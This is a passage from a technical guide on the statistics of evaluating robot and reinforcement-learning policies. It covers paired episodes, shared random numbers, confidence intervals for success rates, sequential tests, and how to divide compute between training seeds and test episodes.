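$$\sqrt{\frac{640{,}000 + 640{,}000}{20}} \approx 253$$

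and with a correlation of 0.8 it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}280{,}000 - 1{,}024{,}000}{20}} \approx 113$$

Without pairing, the tester would need 100 episodes per side instead of 20 to reach 113. When the two standard deviations are equal, pairing reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor of 1/(1 − r).

Pairing helps less when one of the two sets of scores hardly varies. For example, a good policy may score close to its maximum in every nominal episode. If its standard deviation is 200 in the nominal environment and 800 under the disturbance, the same correlation of 0.8 reduces the standard error only from 184 to 146. Pairing can also increase the standard error. If one policy swerves left and the other right, a start that helps the first may hinder the second, and a correlation of −0.2 in the original example raises the standard error from 253 to 277.

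To benefit from pairing, the tester has to compute all 20 differences, take their standard deviation and divide it by √20 to get the standard error. A two-sample test on the same data ignores the pairing, so its standard error is still 253.

When the outcome is success or failure, the calculation reduces to counting the episodes whose outcome changed. Suppose a policy succeeds in 190 of 200 episodes without a disturbance and in 170 with it. If 20 successes became failures and no failures became successes, the 10-point drop has a standard error of 2.1 points. If 28 successes became failures and 8 failures became successes, the drop is the same but the standard error is 2.9 points, almost the same as with unpaired episodes. The success rates are identical in both cases, so a paper should also report how many episodes changed in each direction.

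Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around such pairs in *LIBERO-MOR*. It tests vision-language-action models (policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input) on 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each task has five seeds, so a model runs 200 episodes without a disturbance. The model then repeats them under each of 22 disturbances at each of three strengths, for another 13,200 episodes. Each disturbed episode has the same task, seed index and initial-state identifier as its undisturbed partner.

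The same 200 undisturbed episodes serve as the reference for all 66 combinations of disturbance and strength. This saves a lot of computing, but any error in the reference affects all 66 measured drops in success rate. One model, UniVLA, succeeded in 79% of its undisturbed episodes, with a standard error of about 2.9 points if the episodes are independent. If that score were 3 points too high by chance, all 66 of its drops would look 3 points too large. Error from easy starts mostly cancels, though, because the disturbed episodes use the same starts.

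Chen, Li and colleagues report success rates and their ratios, and leave episode-level uncertainty to future work. Their design would support that analysis, because the identifiers are enough to count how many episodes changed from success to failure and how many changed from failure to success. It would also allow matched comparisons between models. Without disturbances, AVA-VLA succeeded in 95% of episodes and CogACT in 94%, a difference of two episodes out of 200. The paired outcomes would show whether the two models fail from the same starting states.

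### Reusing the random numbers as well

A start is only one of the things that two episodes can share. If the simulator or the disturbance has random draws, the tester can reuse those too, a technique known in simulation research as common random numbers. Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, a paper first published in 2000, used it to search for good policies. Their simulator has no random number generator of its own. It takes the state, the action and a supplied random number, and returns the next state:

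$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, p_t)$$

They call a starting state together with its list of numbers $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ a scenario. Given the same scenario, a deterministic policy always produces the same episode. The average score over a fixed set of $m$ scenarios is therefore a deterministic function of the policy, which a standard optimiser can maximise.

Ng and Jordan used only 30 scenarios to train a policy to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal 1 kilometre away while the rider's balance shifted at random. They repeated the training ten times and tested each policy on 50 rides. The policies' median distances ranged from 0.995 to 1.07 kilometres, so they rode almost straight to the goal.

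Another experiment shows that reusing random numbers works best when each number has the same effect for every policy. On a 5-by-5 grid, each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction, and a particular number always produced the same slip. Ng and Jordan then scrambled the numbers differently for each combination of state and action. This left every probability unchanged, but the search found somewhat worse policies. In a push test, drawing a shared list of pushes in advance ensures that each number on the list produces the same push for every policy.

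Test episodes can also share the random numbers used to sample actions. If the policy's action is its mean plus its standard deviation times a standard normal draw, the tester can store the draws and reuse them under another disturbance. This makes sense for comparing one policy in two conditions, but less sense for comparing policies with different networks, because the same draw may push one robot forwards and the other off balance.

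### Why the match fades

Two episodes with identical starts and random numbers still diverge once anything differs between them, such as a push. The push moves the robot, the policy responds to the new state, and the feet land at different times. In a task with contacts and falls, small differences can grow quickly. If a gap of 1 millimetre doubled every 50 steps, it would pass 1 metre after 500 steps.

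As a rough example, suppose a return's variance builds up evenly over 1,000 steps, and two episodes match perfectly for 200 steps and are unrelated afterwards. Their returns then have a correlation of 0.2. With standard deviations of 800 and 20 pairs of episodes, pairing lowers the standard error of the difference in mean return from 253 to 226. A correlation of 0.8 would lower it to 113. Pairing therefore tends to help less when episodes are long or disturbances come early. Two different policies may also diverge from the first step, though their returns can still be correlated if a difficult start is difficult for both.

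Reusing stored starts takes almost no effort, so they are worth keeping even if the correlation is weak. But a weak correlation is a reason not to assume that r will be 0.8 when planning a test. A pilot of 20 or 30 pairs gives a rough estimate of r, and the standard deviation of the actual differences reflects the correlation that occurred.

### What more training seeds don't fix

A shared bank has a cost when the tester wants an algorithm's average score and not a difference between two algorithms. With K policies and one episode from each of m shared starts, the variance of the overall average is approximately

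$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar R) \approx \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{K m}$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the between-seed variance and $\sigma_S^2$ is the part of a start's difficulty that all the policies share. The last term covers everything else, including starts that are hard for only one policy. The middle term does not depend on K, because if the 20 starts in the bank happen to be easy, they are easy for every policy.

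Take $\sigma_B$ = 300, $\sigma_S$ = 640 and $\sigma_E$ = 480:

| Policies | Starts in the bank | Episodes in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 202 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Unlimited | 20 | Unlimited | 143 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 142 |

Enlarging the bank to 200 starts does as much as training an unlimited number of policies, and it needs no new training runs.

The usual standard error, computed from the spread of the five policies' averages, is too small because all five policies share the same bank of starting states. If those states happen to be easier or harder than usual, the averages shift together and the spread doesn't reflect it. In the first row, this method gives about 142, while the true standard error is 202. Giving each policy its own 20 random starts would lower the true standard error to 156, but a comparison between two algorithms would then lose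 the benefit of pairing. A large shared bank keeps that benefit and also reduces the error from the choice of starts.

When algorithms are compared from the same starting states, any difficulty those states add for all of them cancels out. But some starting states may favour one algorithm, and using more training seeds doesn't reduce that bias.

### Testing on starts from training

A policy can also score well because it was trained on the test starts. To measure this effect, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, limited the number of starts used in training and then tested the policy from 100 others. In Thrower, one of their tasks, a robot arm throws a ball into a box whose position varies with the start. They also widened the range of initial states at test time by multiplying the initial state by a constant.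 Scores closer to zero are better.

| Starts used in training | Normal test range | 20 times wider | 100 times wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −78.4 | −84.8 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −56.7 | −70.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

On new starts, the policy trained from one start scored 51 points lower than the policy trained from 100. Training from five starts was enough to remove most of that gap. Widening the range of starts a hundredfold lowered the score of the policy trained from 100 starts by only 9 points.

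The number of training starts needed depends on the task. In Reacher, where a two-link arm has to touch a target, policies trained from a single start scored about −11 on new starts, as did those trained from 100. In Thrower, where only one of five possible boxes is correct, Zhang and colleagues still found a gap between training starts and new starts after training on 100. A Thrower policy trained from one start at first improved on new starts and then got worse as training continued, a decline that a tester would have missed by looking only at the training start.

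Most locomotion training draws a new starting state for every episode, so a policy can rarely memorise specific starts. The risk is greater in benchmarks with a short published list of starts. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised the block positions in CALVIN, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, within the range that training had covered. Every policy they tested did worse. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes most scores above 90% on the original LIBERO tasks to memorised training examples, though it makes that argument in support of its own replacement benchmark. Tests can also vary the robot's starting pose as a disturbance. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a version of LIBERO that varies the starting pose, camera, lighting and layout of objects.

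Researchers can overfit to a bank of starting states by using its scores to choose between policies, even if they never train on it. Suppose 20 saved versions of a policy are equally good, and a team picks the one with the highest average score over 20 shared starts. If episode scores have a standard deviation of 800 points and a correlation of 0.8 between versions on the same start, the winner's score will be about 150 points too high on average.

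Ng and Jordan prove that the problem can be much worse in principle. In their example, every action has an even chance of earning +1 or −1, so every policy has an expected value of 0. But there are infinitely many actions, and the simulator uses a different rule for each one to convert random numbers into outcomes. For any finite set of scenarios the tester fixes, some action earns +1 in all of them, and a search over policies could pick it. Real simulators are far less contrived, and Ng and Jordan also prove that the estimates are reliable when the policies and the simulator are simple enough.

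The remedy is to use one bank for development and another for the final result. *Harness VLA* (2026) does this on a small scale. For each LIBERO task, it uses seed 0 to explore and build a memory, and reports results only from ten other seeds with new initial states.

### Making two episodes begin alike

Gymnasium, the standard library for these tasks, starts each MuJoCo robot from a reference pose and adds a little noise. In Hopper and Walker2d, the noise is uniform between −0.005 and 0.005 for every position and velocity. In HalfCheetah, it is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 for positions, and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 for velocities. The `reset_noise_scale` setting controls the size of the noise, and a value of zero makes every episode start from the same state.

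Random starts in Hopper therefore have the robot standing almost upright and almost still. A hundred of them don't show how the policy performs when the robot begins off balance or mid-hop. The tester can build a more varied set of starting states by saving states from the middle of episodes, but should take them from several policies, because states from one policy's gait would give that policy an advantage.

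Storing the states themselves is safer than storing the seeds that produced them. If the tester adds a loose box to Hopper's path, the reset code also draws random numbers for the box's positions and velocities, so the same seed gives the robot different velocities. A block fixed to the floor doesn't cause this problem, because it has no positions or velocities to draw. LIBERO's tasks come with files of saved initial states, so LIBERO-MOR can match episodes by identifier.

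Resetting an episode can require more than restoring positions and velocities. MuJoCo also stores the simulation time, the internal state of some actuators, any external forces still being applied, and the contact solver's previous solution, which it uses as a first guess at the next step. A push continues until the code clears it, even into the next episode. Outside the physics engine, the tester has to reset the step counter, any queue of delayed commands, and the policy's memory, if it has one.

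The starting states, the disturbances and the sampled actions each need a separate random number generator. If they share one, a policy that stays up longer uses more random numbers, so its next episode starts from a different state than the other policy's. The code gives no error when this happens. Seeding a generator separately for each episode prevents the mismatch. A shared evaluation seed like RobustRLlib's ensures matching episodes only if the code keeps the generators separate.

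Simulators that run thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor make it harder to repeat a test exactly, for two reasons. First, they often restart each robot as soon as it falls and draw its new starting state from a shared random number generator, so a robot's start can depend on which others have just fallen. Using stored starting states solves this. Second, rounding makes the result of a sum depend slightly on the order in which the numbers are added, and parallel hardware may not use the same order every time. Two runs with the same start and the same random numbers can therefore differ in the last decimal place, and after a few hundred steps of contact one robot may fall while the other keeps walking.

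A simple check is to run the nominal test twice with nothing changed and subtract the returns episode by episode. If the system is repeatable and all the random numbers are stored, every difference is zero. Otherwise, the standard deviation of the differences shows how much of a measured drop in return could come from the machine alone.

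## How many episodes does each test condition need?

About 100 episodes per condition will estimate a success rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 400 will estimate it to within 5. With 20 episodes, a tester can detect a large drop in performance but will often miss a rare fall. Measuring the worst outcomes can take thousands of episodes. These counts are for one frozen policy, with a new starting state and new random draws in each episode, and running more episodes is not a substitute for more training runs.

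### From the spread to the count

If n returns have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their mean is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean. For a margin of ±E, the tester therefore needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{E}\right)^2$$

With s = 800, a margin of ±100 requires 246 episodes and a margin of ±50 requires 984. Twenty episodes give a margin of ±351, or ±374 with the small-sample correction, which replaces 1.96 with 2.09 because s is an estimate.

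An episode count that is enough for one test condition may be far too small for another. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully) ran each trained policy for 256 episodes and measured the spread of returns by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of a return from the median return. Each policy was trained and tested under the same kind of noise. For SAC on the four-legged Ant, the MAD was 1.7 with random starting states and 119 when noise also affected the actions. If the two distributions have the same shape, the noisier condition needs roughly 5,000 times as many episodes for the same precision. On HalfCheetah, adding action noise raised the MAD only from 151 to 210, which would about double the number of episodes needed.

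### When the robot either recovers or falls

A push often splits the episodes into those where the robot recovers and keeps collecting reward and those where it falls and the episode ends. The obstacle in Eysenbach and Levine's Pusher test has a similar effect, since the puck either gets around the blocks or hits them. The returns then have two peaks. If a robot scores about 3,000 when it recovers and 600 when it falls, and it falls in 40% of episodes, its mean return is 2,040, but hardly any episodes score close to that.

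Let p be the probability of a fall, Δ the gap between the peaks and w the standard deviation within each peak. The overall variance is

$$s^2 = w^2 + p(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

With w = 100 and a fall rate of 5%, the true mean is 2,880 and s is about 530, nearly all of it due to the falls. But 36% of tests with 20 episodes will contain no falls (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). In those tests, the sample mean is about 3,000, the sample standard deviation is about 100, and the 95% interval is roughly 3,000 ± 47, which excludes the true mean. The interval therefore misses the true mean in at least 36% of tests, when it should miss in 5%. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by resampling the observed episodes, has the same problem, because resampling 20 recoveries never produces a fall. With 100 episodes, the chance of seeing no falls drops to 0.6%.

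A paper can avoid much of this by reporting the fall rate with its own interval, next to the average return of the episodes in each group.

An average can hide how often a policy fails. Flageat and colleagues imagine a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. Its average score matches that of a robot that always cooks a decent breakfast. They propose scoring a policy by its mean return minus a multiple of the median absolute deviation (MAD), and they recommend replacing the mean with the median when there are few episodes. The median and the MAD both resist outliers, however, so they can hide falls.

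Neither version helps with their example if every superb breakfast gets the same score. More than half of the episodes then have exactly the median score, so the MAD is zero and the two robots tie. If the median replaces the mean, the robot that burns the eggs ranks higher. The standard deviation, which they include as an alternative in an appendix, would reflect the burnt eggs. In a push test, the falls are what the tester wants to find, so discounting them as outliers makes little sense.

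### Intervals for a success rate

If a policy succeeds in k of n episodes, the estimated success rate is p̂ = k/n. At a true rate of p its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a true success rate of 0.9, the standard error is 0.067 for 20 episodes and 0.030 for 100. The simple interval, the observed success rate ± 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For 18 successes in 20 episodes it extends to 103%, and for 20 in 20 it has zero width.

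The Wilson interval fixes this by asking which true rates are compatible with the result, using the standard error that each candidate rate would imply. With z = 1.96, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If a policy succeeds in k episodes, the lower limit of its 95% interval is the success rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer successes would have that probability.

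| Successes | Simple interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 76.9% to 103.1% | 69.9% to 97.2% | 68.3% to 98.8% |
| 90 of 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.2% to 100% |

Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, and usually more often. Wilson intervals contain it close to 95% of the time on average, though coverage can be lower at some rates. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for a safety claim, and Wilson is a reasonable default for a plot.

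A run with no failures still leaves room for a substantial failure rate. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate q at which n successes in a row would have a probability of 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a policy never fails during testing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 25.9% after 10 episodes (the number in Eysenbach and Levine's button-press test), 13.9% after 20 and 3.0% after 100. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 episodes without a failure.

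Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, use a slightly tighter bound than Clopper–Pearson. They add a random number between 0 and 1 to the success count, which makes the confidence level exactly 95% instead of at least 95%. They tested a robot trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with 50 trials in each of two altered scenes. In the scene without other red objects, the robot succeeded 38 times, which gave a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. With a second red object in view, it succeeded four times, and the bound was 3.5%. A user who requires a 60% success rate could accept the robot in the first scene but not in the second.

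Because of the random number, two analysts with the same 38 successes can get different bounds. But Vincent and colleagues' way of choosing n is useful with either kind of bound. The tester sets n by choosing a confidence level and a limit on how far the bound may fall below the true success rate on average. The limit applies at the true rate where this average shortfall is largest. At 95% confidence and 50 trials, the largest average shortfall is 11.8 percentage points.

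### The worst few per cent of episodes

Low quantiles and averages of the worst outcomes depend on a small part of the data. In a test with 20 episodes, an average of one return falls below the true 5th percentile, and 36% of tests this size have none. Even when returns are bell-shaped, these measures need several times as many episodes as the mean. The table gives the approximate number needed for a standard error of 80 when s = 800.

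| Measure | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Mean | 100 |
| 5th percentile | 450 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 610 |
| 1st percentile | 1,400 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 2,100 |

Two-peaked returns make this much worse. If the same robot falls in 4% of episodes, its true 5th percentile is about 2,770, at the bottom edge of the recoveries. A tester who runs 100 episodes and reports the fifth-lowest return has a 37% chance of seeing at least five falls, which would put the reported figure near 600. With 1,000 episodes and the fiftieth-lowest return, the chance of reporting a fall's return is still about 7%.

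The mean of the worst 5% doesn't jump in this way, but it magnifies errors in the fall rate. Suppose the robot scores exactly 3,000 when it recovers and exactly 600 when it falls, which happens in 2% of episodes. Two-fifths of the worst 5% are then falls and the rest are recoveries, so their mean is 2,040. One extra percentage point of falls lowers the overall mean by 24 and the mean of the worst 5% by 480, which is 20 times as much. The number of episodes needed for a given standard error grows with the square of that factor, so a standard error of 100 takes about 12 episodes for the overall mean and about 4,500 for the mean of the worst 5%. Reporting the fall rate and the typical return after a fall provides most of the same information with far fewer episodes.

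Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of returns instead of one summary of it, because a policy with a good average can have a long tail of poor results. For every return x at once, the bound limits the share of episodes that score x or less. The standard version, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, adds a fixed allowance to the observed share:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

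where 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence the allowance is 27 percentage points for 20 episodes and 12 for 100, and getting it down to 5 takes 600. After 100 episodes, then, the tester can't rule out that 12% of episodes score lower than anything seen so far. Vincent and colleagues use an exact calculation that is always somewhat tighter. They checked it on five simulated manipulation tasks with changed colours, building 100 bounds per task from 40 episodes each. The bounds held in 91% to 97% of cases, against a target of 95%.

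### Counting for a difference

To measure a difference, the tester uses the standard deviation of the difference in place of s. If s = 800 on both sides and r is the correlation between paired returns, a margin of ±100 takes these counts:

| What the tester estimates | Episodes on each side |
|---|---|
| One policy's mean return | 246 |
| Difference, separate starts | 492 |
| Paired difference, r = 0.2 | 394 |
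| Paired difference, r = 0.5 | 246 |
| Paired difference, r = 0.8 | 99 |

Estimating a paired difference takes fewer episodes than estimating an absolute level only when r is above 0.5. Roughly the same holds for success rates. If disturbance lowers the success rate from 95% to 85% and no episode changes from failure to success, estimating the drop with a margin of ±5 points takes 139 pairs, compared with 269 episodes per condition without pairing.

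These counts are enough to give an interval of the chosen width, but detecting a difference reliably takes more episodes. If the true difference is 100 and the margin is ±100, the interval has only a 50% chance of excluding zero. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many episodes, or 201 pairs instead of 99 when r = 0.8.

### What a pilot run can miss

All of these formulas need s, which the tester doesn't know before running any episodes. A pilot of 20 to 30 episodes gives a first estimate, but it has to use the disturbed condition, because the nominal spread is a poor predictor of the spread after a push. For bell-shaped returns, a pilot of 20 can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 25%, and the tester will then plan for only 56% of the episodes required.

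If falls are rare, a pilot can greatly underestimate how many episodes are needed. With the earlier fall rate of 5%, a margin of ±50 takes 436 episodes, but the estimate from a pilot that happens to contain no falls will be only 16.

A tester can avoid the problem by using a cautious upper limit for the standard deviation. For a success-or-failure result, the standard deviation is never more than 0.5, so 97 episodes are always enough for a standard error that gives ±10 percentage points, and 385 are enough for ±5. For returns, it is at most half the difference between the lowest and highest possible returns. That limit is often too high, so a tester can instead put a plausible fall rate and a realistic gap between the peaks into the two-peak formula. Using separate evaluation seeds for the pilot keeps it from affecting the final result.

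### Adding episodes until the result is significant

An ordinary significance test is no longer valid if a tester finds no clear difference after 20 episodes, adds 20 more and tests again, because each test is another chance of a false positive. If two policies are equally good and the tester applies a 5% test after each of ten equal batches, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of falsely finding a difference is about 19%. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated this with Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, and found that repeating the test as results came in raised its false-positive rate above the 5% limit.

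The valid options are to fix n in advance and test once, or to use a sequential test, which allows the tester to check the results repeatedly. STEP, by Snyder and colleagues, is a sequential test for success rates. The tester sets an error rate and a maximum number of trials. Before the first trial, STEP calculates which pairs of success counts justify stopping at each step, and it spreads the permitted error over the steps. The table shows how long STEP took on real robots, at an error rate of 5%, and in simulation, at 1%.

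| Task | Success rates | Trials available on each side | STEP stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up a spill (real) | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Fold a towel (real) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Put a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stack cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |
| Put a carrot on a plate (real) | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |

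Two of these are robustness tests of a single policy. The spill test changed the towel and mug, and the carrot test made distracting objects more common. The nine-point drop in the carrot test looks like a real effect, but 100 trials on each side were too few to establish it. Snyder and colleagues calculate that the test would need a budget of 500 trials if the true rates matched the observed ones. A standard fixed-size calculation gives a similar figure, about 445 on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

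STEP works only for success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to returns with N-SCORE. The tester first rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1. A running total of evidence X starts at 1, and each pair of episodes multiplies it:

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\bigl[1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\bigr]$$

Here r₁ and r₀ are the two policies' scores, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method sets using only earlier results. If policy 1 is no better than policy 0, X doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The tester can therefore stop as soon as X reaches 20 and claim a difference at the 5% level. With ξ fixed at 0.5, if policy 1 scores 1 and policy 0 scores 0 in every pair, X passes 20 on the eighth pair.

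Twenty episodes per policy can be enough to distinguish some pairs of policies but far too few for others. Snyder and colleagues trained policies with four common algorithms on MuJoCo tasks and ran each frozen policy for 1,000 episodes in the nominal environment. N-SCORE needed 15 episodes per policy to distinguish the SAC and TD3 policies on HalfCheetah and 20 on Hopper, where the mean scores were 2,489 and 3,235. It needed 220 on Pusher, where the means were −32.4 and −35.7. On a pole-balancing task where both policies scored close to the maximum of 1,000, the comparison was still inconclusive after all 1,000 episodes.

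The choice of score also affects how many episodes are needed. In five simulated manipulation tasks with up to 200 trials per policy, it took far fewer trials to reach a decision with partial credit for completed steps than with only success or failure. For putting away a container, N-SCORE needed 33 trials with partial credit, while STEP needed 169 with success or failure. In a push test, scoring the distance a robot travels before falling might also reduce the number of trials, but a policy that gets further before falling isn't necessarily less likely to fall.

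N-SCORE requires the lowest and highest possible returns in advance, and a needlessly wide range means it needs more episodes, because every difference becomes smaller relative to the range. It also requires new starting states throughout, because repeating a short bank of states doesn't give independent evidence.

Snyder and colleagues warn that running all policies from the same starts can make a test overconfident if the policies' returns are negatively correlated. To correct existing data, they suggest keeping only one randomly chosen policy's result from each start, which discards half the episodes when there are two policies. The warning is correct for tests that assume independent results, but the correction appears unnecessary for N-SCORE's guarantee because the expected multiplier depends only on the two policies' mean scores, not on how their scores are correlated.

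Stopping a test early usually makes the estimated difference between policies too large, because the test tends to stop when luck has exaggerated the gap. For a plot of performance against push strength, a fixed number of episodes per condition is simpler and gives unbiased means. Sequential tests are most useful when each episode takes a lot of time or compute and the tester only needs to know which policy is better.

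Testing many conditions also raises the chance of a false positive. With 24 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one is 71%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, which raises N-SCORE's threshold from 20 to 480. Because evidence multiplies across episodes, reaching 480 takes only about twice as many episodes as reaching 20.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trials needed to rank several policies. It gives a larger share of the permitted error to comparisons that look easy, and when one of those is settled, its share passes to the remaining comparisons. The initial guess about which comparisons are easy can come from a simulator. A wrong guess doesn't invalidate the ranking, but the tester has to make the guess before collecting results. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up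 to 50% fewer robot trials than existing rigorous approaches.

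## How many training seeds are needed, and how do they trade off against episodes?

With five training seeds per algorithm, a tester can reliably detect a difference between two algorithms only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation between policies trained from different seeds. "Reliably" here means an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Using ten seeds per algorithm lowers the detectable difference to about 1.3 standard deviations, and using 17 lowers it to one. Once each policy has run for 20 to 100 episodes, running more seldom helps much, because it only measures the same few policies more precisely.

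### Two sources of error

Suppose a tester trains K policies with different seeds and runs each for n independent episodes under one test condition. The return of policy k in episode j is

$$R_{kj} = \mu + a_k + e_{kj}$$

where μ is the algorithm's mean return, $a_k$ is the amount by which policy k's true mean differs from μ, and $e_{kj}$ is the luck of one episode. The variance of $a_k$ is the between-seed variance, $\sigma_B^2$, and the variance of $e_{kj}$ is the within-policy variance, $\sigma_W^2$. Averaging over policies reduces both, while averaging over episodes reduces only the within-policy part:

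$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar R) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{Kn}$$

*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) derives this formula. The two parts add because the episode errors average to zero for any given policy. If all the policies share a small bank of starting states, the formula needs another term, which more seeds don't reduce.

As an invented example, take $\sigma_B$ = 600 and $\sigma_W$ = 800:

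| Policies | Episodes per policy | Episodes in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 280 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 271 |
| 5 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 268 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 198 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

With five policies, running five times as many episodes lowers the standard error by 9 points. Training five more policies lowers it by 82.

A team that treats the 100 episodes from five policies as 100 independent results will get the wrong standard error. The overall standard deviation is √(600² + 800²) = 1,000, and dividing by √100 gives 100. That would be right for 100 policies with one episode each, but the true figure for five policies is 280. The true standard error exceeds the naive one by a factor of

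$$\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between two episodes of the same policy, 0.36 in this example. The mistake gets worse with more episodes. At 100 per policy, the naive standard error is 45 and the true one is 271, six times as large.

The correct standard error is the standard deviation of the K policies' average returns, divided by √K. This includes both sources of error. In the example, the averages over 20 episodes have a standard deviation of √(600² + 800²/20) = 626, so the standard error for five policies is 626/√5 = 280. To allow for the small number of policies, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean for five policies (±777) and 2.26 for ten (±448).

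Planning a study requires separate estimates of the two variances. The tester computes the variance of returns within each policy and averages these variances to get $\sigma_W^2$. The tester then subtracts $\sigma_W^2/n$ from the variance of the policy averages to get $\sigma_B^2$, here 392,000 − 32,000 = 360,000. This estimate can be negative by chance, in which case testers usually set it to zero.

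### Dividing a fixed budget

Let $c_T$ be the cost of a training run and $c_E$ the cost of a test episode. A budget C then pays for K = C/($c_T$ + n$c_E$) policies. Putting this into the variance formula gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar R) = \frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_B^2 + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{n}\right)(c_T + n\,c_E)$$

When the brackets are multiplied out, one term grows with n ($\sigma_B^2 c_E n$) and one shrinks ($\sigma_W^2 c_T/n$). Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of episodes per policy is

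$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_E}\times\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}}$$

Bjorck and colleagues trained each policy for 1,000 episodes. If a training episode took as much compute as a test episode, the ratio of training compute to compute per test episode would be 1,000, and the invented example would give n* = 42. Training also involves updating the networks, so the real ratio is higher, and a ratio of 10,000 would give 133. The exact choice matters little, since at a ratio of 1,000, using 20 or 100 test episodes instead of 42 raises the compute needed for a given precision by about 3%. Using only one, however, multiplies it by more than two and a half.

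Bjorck and colleagues estimated both variances from ten policies and ten episodes per policy on five simulated tasks, in which the controller learns from camera images. The table converts their variances to standard deviations and applies the formula with a cost ratio of 1,000. The last column shows how much the standard error falls when each policy is run for 100 episodes instead of ten.

| Task | Between-seed SD | Within-policy SD | Best n | Gain from 100 episodes |
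|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 283 | 44 | 5 | 0.1% |
| Hopper | 99 | 21 | 7 | 0.2% |
| Acrobot | 76 | 106 | 44 | 8% |
| Finger turn | 235 | 379 | 51 | 10% |
| Reacher | 188 | 420 | 71 | 16% |

Doubling the number of policies would reduce the standard error by 29% in every task. Bjorck and colleagues chose these tasks because results varied unusually widely between seeds, so extra episodes may help more in other tasks.

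The formula for n* gives the best number of episodes for estimating one mean return under one condition, and it can be misleading for other purposes. With 24 conditions, adding one episode to each takes 24 times as many extra episodes, and the best n in the invented example falls from 42 to 9. Nine episodes per policy under each condition are enough to estimate the algorithm's average return, but they give only a very rough estimate of how often a particular policy falls.

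The formula also depends on $\sigma_B$, which a pilot with three or four seeds estimates badly. If the pilot policies happen to score alike, the estimate may be close to zero, and the formula will then give thousands of episodes on very few policies. A budget that covers only two policies is too small whatever the value of n, because the 95% interval then extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the mean.

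### What five seeds can detect

To compare two algorithms with K seeds each, let s be the standard deviation of the policy averages and Δ the true difference between the algorithms. For an 80% chance of a significant result,

$$K \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{\Delta^2}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{n}}$$

This is slightly too low when K is small, because the tester has to estimate s. The table includes the correction and uses s = 626 from the invented example.

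| Seeds per algorithm | Smallest detectable difference, in SDs | In points |
|---|---|---|
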